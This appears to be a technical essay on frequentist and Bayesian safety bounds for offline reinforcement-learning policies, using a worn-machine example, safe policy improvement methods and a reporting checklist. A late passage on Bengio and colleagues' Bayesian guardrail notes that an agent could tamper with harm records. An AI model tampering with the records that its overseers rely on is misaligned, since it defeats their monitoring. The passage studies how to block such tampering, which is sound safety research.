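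The bootstrap assigns zero probability to events missing from the data, as do the confidence regions that rule out unseen transitions. After 18 good outcomes in the three-outcome example, it gives a bound of 0.25. The nominal failure rate is 20%, but this bound fails in 48% of logs if u is 0.04 and in 83% if u is 0.01.

*Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2026) reports better coverage on RiverSwim, using 1,000 simulated logs for each setting. With at least 500 recorded transitions, nominal 95% intervals for the values of fixed policies covered the truth about 92% to 97% of the time, and nominal 90% intervals about 87% to 94%. The results for 90% intervals are more relevant to a 95% lower bound, because the lower end of a 90% interval is a 95% lower bound if the misses split evenly between the two sides. Coverage was worst for rarely visited states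 and actions and, when the target was the best possible value, for logs with episodes of only ten steps. The theory allows the logging policy to depend on past events, but requires every state and action to keep appearing as the log grows.

For neural networks, a common substitute for posterior sampling is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same log from different random starting points. Suppose an analyst reports the lowest estimate from a five-member ensemble as the lower bound. Even if the members were posterior draws, this bound would exceed the policy's true return with probability 1/6. In practice, the members share their data and design, so they can all make the same mistake.

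Putting a set around the value estimates doesn't solve this by itself. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares boxes, convex hulls and ellipsoids of possible action values and takes the worst case over each. The worst case is the same for every policy with a box, but depends on the policy with a convex hull or an ellipsoid. An analyst can learn how often a bound from an ensemble will fail only by running a violation test on a similar problem, not from the shape of the set or the bootstrap's coverage in small tabular problems.

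### Errors that affect both guarantees

Frequentist and Bayesian bounds share several assumptions about the log. If one of these assumptions is false, more data can make the bound worse, as with the mechanic's unrecorded visits.

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded cause that influences both the action and its outcome. Suppose a machine starts each day in good condition with probability 0.5, independently of the day before. At full speed, it survives the day with probability 0.95 if it is in good condition and 0.65 otherwise. The operator can hear the difference and runs it at full speed only on good days, but nobody records the sound. The logged survival rate at full speed is therefore about 0.95, and 1,000 such records give a 95% lower bound of about 6.4 on the return. Under a policy that always uses full speed, the machine survives each day with probability 0.80 on average, so the policy's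 true return is 3.57, which is below the bound. Wang and colleagues point to 2024 work by Shi and others on confidence intervals that allow for unobserved confounding.

The state description can also be incomplete when the operator has no hidden information. Suppose the operator tosses a coin for the speed each morning, and a full-speed day is safer after a half-speed day (0.95) than after another full-speed day (0.80). The average rate in the log is about 0.88, which suggests a return of about 4.8. A machine that starts rested and then always runs at full speed earns only 4.05. If the log preserves the order of the days, the analyst can detect the problem by comparing full-speed days that followed a half-speed day with those that followed a full-speed day.

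Errors in the rewards carry over to the bound. Petrik and Russell treat rewards as known, and so do Su and colleagues, who note that estimating them may hurt performance on finite samples. Suppose running at full speed causes 0.2 a day in wear that the rewards omit. For a machine with a survival probability of 0.65, the true return is then 1.93 instead of 2.41. The exact frequentist bound after nine survivals in ten days is still 2.20, which is higher than the true return.

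The environment can also change after the log ends, for example when a factory switches to cheaper parts. A standard violation test misses all of these problems, because its simulator draws every outcome from the recorded state and action and keeps the same rules after deployment. To measure how much damage a suspected problem could do, the analyst has to build it into the simulator and hide it from the method.

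### Sets that allow for a changed environment

Another response is to enlarge the ambiguity set so that it covers some departure from the logged environment. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, assume that a fraction ε of outcomes after deployment comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest from the original one. They represent this with a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of plausible probability distributions. The worst-case expected loss is then

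(1 − ε) · (average loss under the estimated distribution) + ε · (largest possible loss).

If losses have no upper limit, the second term is infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore take the largest loss only over a "bulk" region. They use part of the data to ensure, with a stated confidence, that this region contains most of the original distribution, and they control the remaining tail with a separate assumption. The estimated distribution can be Bayesian or frequentist.

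Chen and colleagues study single decisions, but their formula also fits into a Bellman equation. In a finite decision process with bounded rewards, values have a lower limit, so no bulk region is necessary. Let m(s) be the lower bound on the average next-state value that an earlier method would use in state s, and let min v be the value of the worst state. The new operator is

(T̂v)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · [ (1 − ε) · m(s) + ε · min v ].

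If the original operator was a monotone contraction, this one is too. Its bound keeps the original guarantee if at most a fraction ε of each transition vector has changed. For the machine that survived nine of ten days, ε = 0.1 lowers the frequentist bound from 2.20 to 1.96 and the Bayesian bound from 2.34 to 2.06. To cover the case where the machine's operator listens to it, ε would have to be about 0.16, because the real survival probability of 0.80 is 16% below the logged 0.95.

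Chen and colleagues point out that the true ε cannot be learned from the training data alone, so they treat it as a robustness budget and choose it by validation. In one experiment, they predicted house prices in western California from data on the east, choosing ε by testing on separate blocks within the east. Their average error was 13% lower than the closest competing robust method's. In an inventory problem, a large ε made decisions too cautious when nothing had changed. A company with logs from several factories could choose ε similarly, by checking how much each site's survival rates differ from those at the other sites.

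## What safety claim each guarantee supports

For the machine that survived nine of ten full-speed days, the exact frequentist bound on the return is 2.20, and the Bayesian bound under a uniform prior is 2.34. Both are at the 95% level, but they justify different sentences. The frequentist can write:

> We chose the policy before seeing the log. Whatever the machine's survival probability, our method gives a number above the policy's expected discounted return in at most 5% of ten-day logs. For this log it gave 2.20.

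The Bayesian can write:

> Given this log and a uniform prior for the survival probability, there is a 95% probability that the policy's expected discounted return is at least 2.34.

Both sentences also require that each recorded day is an independent draw with the same survival probability, that this probability still applies after deployment, and that the rewards are correct.

The most common mistake is to read a 95% frequentist lower bound of 2.20 as a 95% chance that this policy's return is at least 2.20. That chance depends on the prior as well as the log. It is 97% under a uniform prior but only 52% if the machine came from the supplier whose stock is 90% worn.

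The Bayesian method's lower bound is correct for 95% of logs only on average over the prior, so claiming that rate for every machine is the opposite mistake.

Both bounds apply to the expected return, though people also read them as guarantees of what an individual machine will earn. If the true daily survival probability is 0.8, the expected return is 3.57, but 36% of machines break on the first or second day and return less than 2.20.

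The 95% in "95% safe" is the level chosen when calculating the bound, not a property of the policy. For the same policy and log, choosing 99% instead gives a frequentist bound of 1.81.

### Matching the claim to the decision

A factory making a single decision about one machine has good reason to prefer the Bayesian claim. That claim gives the probability that the policy will do badly given the log, which the manager can weigh against the costs of switching and of waiting. This requires a prior that the manager can defend to others, such as one based on the supplier's failure records and written down before the log arrived.

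Some knowledge of the environment can be used without a prior, so a frequentist can use it as easily as a Bayesian can. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studies a battery owner who buys and sells electricity. The physics of the battery is well known, so only the transitions between ten price levels are uncertain, instead of those for 1,000 state-action pairs.

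The frequentist claim is strongest when one rule has to cover many systems and the parties don't share a prior. If a certifier passes only machines that survive at least nine of ten days, a worn machine has a 4.6% chance of passing, regardless of what anyone believes about the stock. If manufacturers could supply the prior, those with the worst machines would gain the most from an optimistic one.

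The certifier still can't say that 95% of certified machines are sound:

| Share of the stock that is worn | Worn machines that pass | Passing machines that are worn |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 36% |

The guarantee limits the values in the middle column. A buyer who cares about the last column also needs a prior over the stock of machines. The certifier has to count every attempt, because a manufacturer who submits the same worn machine 15 times has about an even chance of getting it certified.

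### Improvement over an existing policy

Often the question is whether a new policy is at least as good as the current one, called the baseline. A natural test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test rejects a policy that is certain to be better. The new policy gets 1 more reward than the baseline in a well-understood state. Both policies then take the same action in a poorly understood state, where the reward is either 10 or −10. The new policy therefore returns 11 or −9, and the baseline returns 10 or −10. The test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10, and would reject even an exact copy of the baseline because −10 is less than 10. Yet the new policy is better than the baseline by exactly 1 in either case.

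The remedy is to compare both policies under the same transition probabilities. Petrik and colleagues look for the policy π that maximizes

min [ ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_B, P) ],

where π_B is the baseline and the minimum runs over all models P in the ambiguity set. In the example this minimum is 1. The baseline always scores 0, so the best policy never scores less than that.

The policy with the largest guaranteed improvement may have to randomize. Suppose one action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first of two models and by 0 under the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2.

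The problem is NP-hard even for a rectangular set and a fixed new policy, because each choice of transition probabilities affects both policies' returns. The problem becomes easy if the baseline's transition probabilities are known exactly. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats them as known, but this can be unsafe when there are few records of the baseline.

The ambiguity set is a confidence region, so the guarantee is frequentist and covers every policy at once. A Bayesian analyst checking one policy can avoid the hard optimization. For each model drawn from the posterior, the analyst subtracts the baseline's return from the new policy's, then reports the δ-quantile of the differences. In the example, every draw gives a difference of 1.

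A frequentist can similarly bound the improvement directly if the baseline generated the log as separate runs, the new policy was fixed without using them, and the baseline sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take. The average of (w − 1) times the run's return, where w is the importance weight from the earlier section, has the improvement as its expected value, so one concentration inequality gives the bound. Runs in which both policies choose the recorded actions with the same probabilities have w = 1 and add nothing to the sum.

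Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, restrict the search instead. Their method, SPIBB, sets a minimum number of records N. For any state-action pair with fewer records, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. Elsewhere it does whatever looks best in the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus

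(4V/(1 − γ)) · √( 2 ln( 2SA·2^S/δ ) / N ),

where V is the largest possible size of a return.

At practical values of N, this allowance is too large to be useful. The paper's gridworld has 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95. For δ = 0.05 and N = 100, the allowance is 57V, although two returns cannot differ by more than 2V. Reducing it to 0.1V takes about 33 million records for each pair that the policy doesn't copy. The evidence that SPIBB is safe with ordinary logs therefore comes mainly from experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and examined the worst 1% of runs as well as the average. A variant that can also reduce the probability of poorly known actions was even safer in these experiments, though it has no such guarantee.

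The 1 − δ in Laroche and colleagues' bounds is a probability over repeatedly collected logs, because their proof uses the same kind of concentration inequality as Petrik and colleagues' and no posterior. They nonetheless call the bounds Bayesian and start from a Bayesian criterion, which requires the new policy to match the baseline with high posterior probability.

Later versions relax parts of the method. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates the baseline from the log and gives a guarantee relative to the true baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the cut-off at N with a rule that limits departures from the baseline more strictly where the estimates are less certain. Its safety theorem also assumes that the error bounds grow on average by at most a factor κ from one step to the next, with κγ below 1.

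Ordinary logs can violate this assumption. Suppose a state-action pair has 400 records and always leads to the same state, which the process reaches in no other way. If the baseline picks one of four actions at random in that state, each action has about 100 records, so its error bound is twice that of the original pair. Then κ is at least 2, and the assumption fails for any γ of 0.5 or more. An analyst has to check the assumption before citing the theorem.

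### Expected return and the chance of harm

Suppose policy A always returns 1, while policy B returns 1.1 in 99% of runs and −8.9 in the rest. Both have an expected return of 1. With enough data, the lower bound for each approaches 1, but one run of B in 100 still returns −8.9, because more data reduces uncertainty about the model but not the randomness within it.

A lower bound on expected return limits the chance of a bad run only loosely. No run of the machine can return more than 10, so an expected return of at least 2.34 implies that a run returns less than 1.5 with probability at most 90%. If the survival probability is 0.636, the value that produces this bound, the actual probability of such a run is 36%.

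It is better to bound the probability of harm directly. The analyst can replace the rewards with a cost of 1 the first time the process enters a harmful state, and add up the cost over a fixed number of days without discounting. The expected total cost is the probability of harm, and the same methods give an upper bound on it. If harm means that the machine breaks within five days, its probability is 1 − q⁵, where q is the daily probability of survival. After nine survivals in ten days, the frequentist 95% upper bound on the probability of harm is 92% and the Bayesian one is 90%. The posterior mean is 54%.

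A claim that the probability of harm is below some limit, at a given confidence level, contains two probabilities, which reports should keep separate. Suppose a Bayesian report gives a harm probability of at most 0.1%, with 95% posterior probability. Harm could be certain in the remaining 5% of the posterior, so the overall probability of harm could be as high as 5.1%. When the tolerable probability of harm is far below δ (5% in this example), the report should use a smaller δ or also give the posterior mean probability of harm.

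A safety claim also depends on the period it covers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that a 10% chance of harm per action becomes about a 93% chance over 25 actions.

### Worst cases over plausible hypotheses

Some work on cautious AI systems considers only hypotheses with high posterior weight, each describing the whole world, and takes the worst case among them. These systems keep collecting data as they act, so the guarantee has to hold at all times simultaneously.

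Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over these models, but sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action instead. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody specified that event as bad.

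1. For an event E, consider a model that agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.
2. Until E happens, both models assign the same probability to everything the agent observes, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays constant.
3. The posterior weight of the true model rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior weight is at most 1/c.
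4. While the agent keeps the model from step 1, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action, or defers to the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the model from step 1. If w is one in a million, keeping this probability below 5% requires 1 − β to be below 0.00000005. With β = 0.95, the theorem guarantees nothing unless w is above 5%.

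The proof assumes that the agent's countable set of models includes the true environment, that a program of limited complexity can detect E, and that observed rewards always exceed some fixed positive number. The mentor may still cause E. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, but they don't show how long this takes. Computing the agent's policy is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

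Bengio and colleagues use a similar argument to decide whether to block a single action. They rank theories by posterior weight and keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. If the true theory's prior weight exceeds α/δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every time and for every action.

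For the supplier with 5% worn machines, suppose harm is a breakdown on the next day, which has probability 10% for a sound machine and 40% for a worn one. With δ = 5%, α must be below 0.25%, and here it is just below. If the machine survives nine of ten days, the worn theory has a posterior weight of 0.5% and stays in the set, so the bound is 40%, although the posterior average is only about 10%. If it survives all ten, the weight is 0.09%, so the worn theory drops out and the bound falls to 10%. That bound is too low if the machine is worn, but the theorem limits the chance of ever making such an error to 5%.

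Both theorems use a Bayesian calculation, but their probability is over data from a fixed true environment, as in a frequentist guarantee. The prior determines which environments the guarantee covers. With α at one in a million and δ = 5%, Bengio and colleagues' theorem covers theories with prior weights above one in 50,000. It doesn't cover a machine whose survival probability has a uniform prior, because each value then has zero prior weight. The posterior quantile can still be used with such a prior.

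Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result for independent data from one fixed distribution. Its bound uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. The bound is valid once there are enough data, but the theorem gives no sample size at which this happens, so it doesn't justify a claim about a particular log.

The experiment tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions and a uniform prior over 1,024 theories. A reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and ends the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail based on the posterior average.

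For large α, the bound was valid much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this average is misleading because the good results came from less dangerous actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because outcomes are still random under the true theory.

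The data must also record harm correctly. As long as the recording works, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α is likely to keep both theories in the set until the recording first fails. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then try to block the first attempt to tamper.

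### A reporting checklist

A reader can judge a bound only if the report gives the conditions along with the number. Here is what each analyst could report for the machine:

| Item | Frequentist report | Bayesian report |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Expected discounted return of always running at full speed, starting with a working machine, with γ = 0.9 | The same |
| Bound and level | 2.20 at 95% | 2.34 at 95% |
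| What was random | The log, for a fixed survival probability | The survival probability, given the log |
| Prior | None | Uniform from 0 to 1; the bound is 2.20 if the prior counts as one extra breakdown and no extra survivals |
| Choice of policy | Before anyone saw the log | At any time, using no evidence about the machine beyond the log and the prior |
| Size of the log | Ten full-speed days, a number set in advance | Ten full-speed days; any decision to stop early used only the recorded outcomes |
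| Data assumptions | Independent days, the same survival probability after deployment, complete rewards | The same |
| Checks | A binomial calculation gives a violation rate of at most 5% for every survival probability | A binomial calculation gives a violation rate of at most 8% for survival probabilities of 0.5 or more |
| Chance of a breakdown within five days | At most 92%, at the 95% level | At most 90%, at the 95% level |

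If a search produced the policy, a frequentist report should also state which records the search used and how many candidates the analyst tested on the remaining records. If the report claims improvement, it should name the baseline policy and confirm that the analyst compared both policies under the same model.
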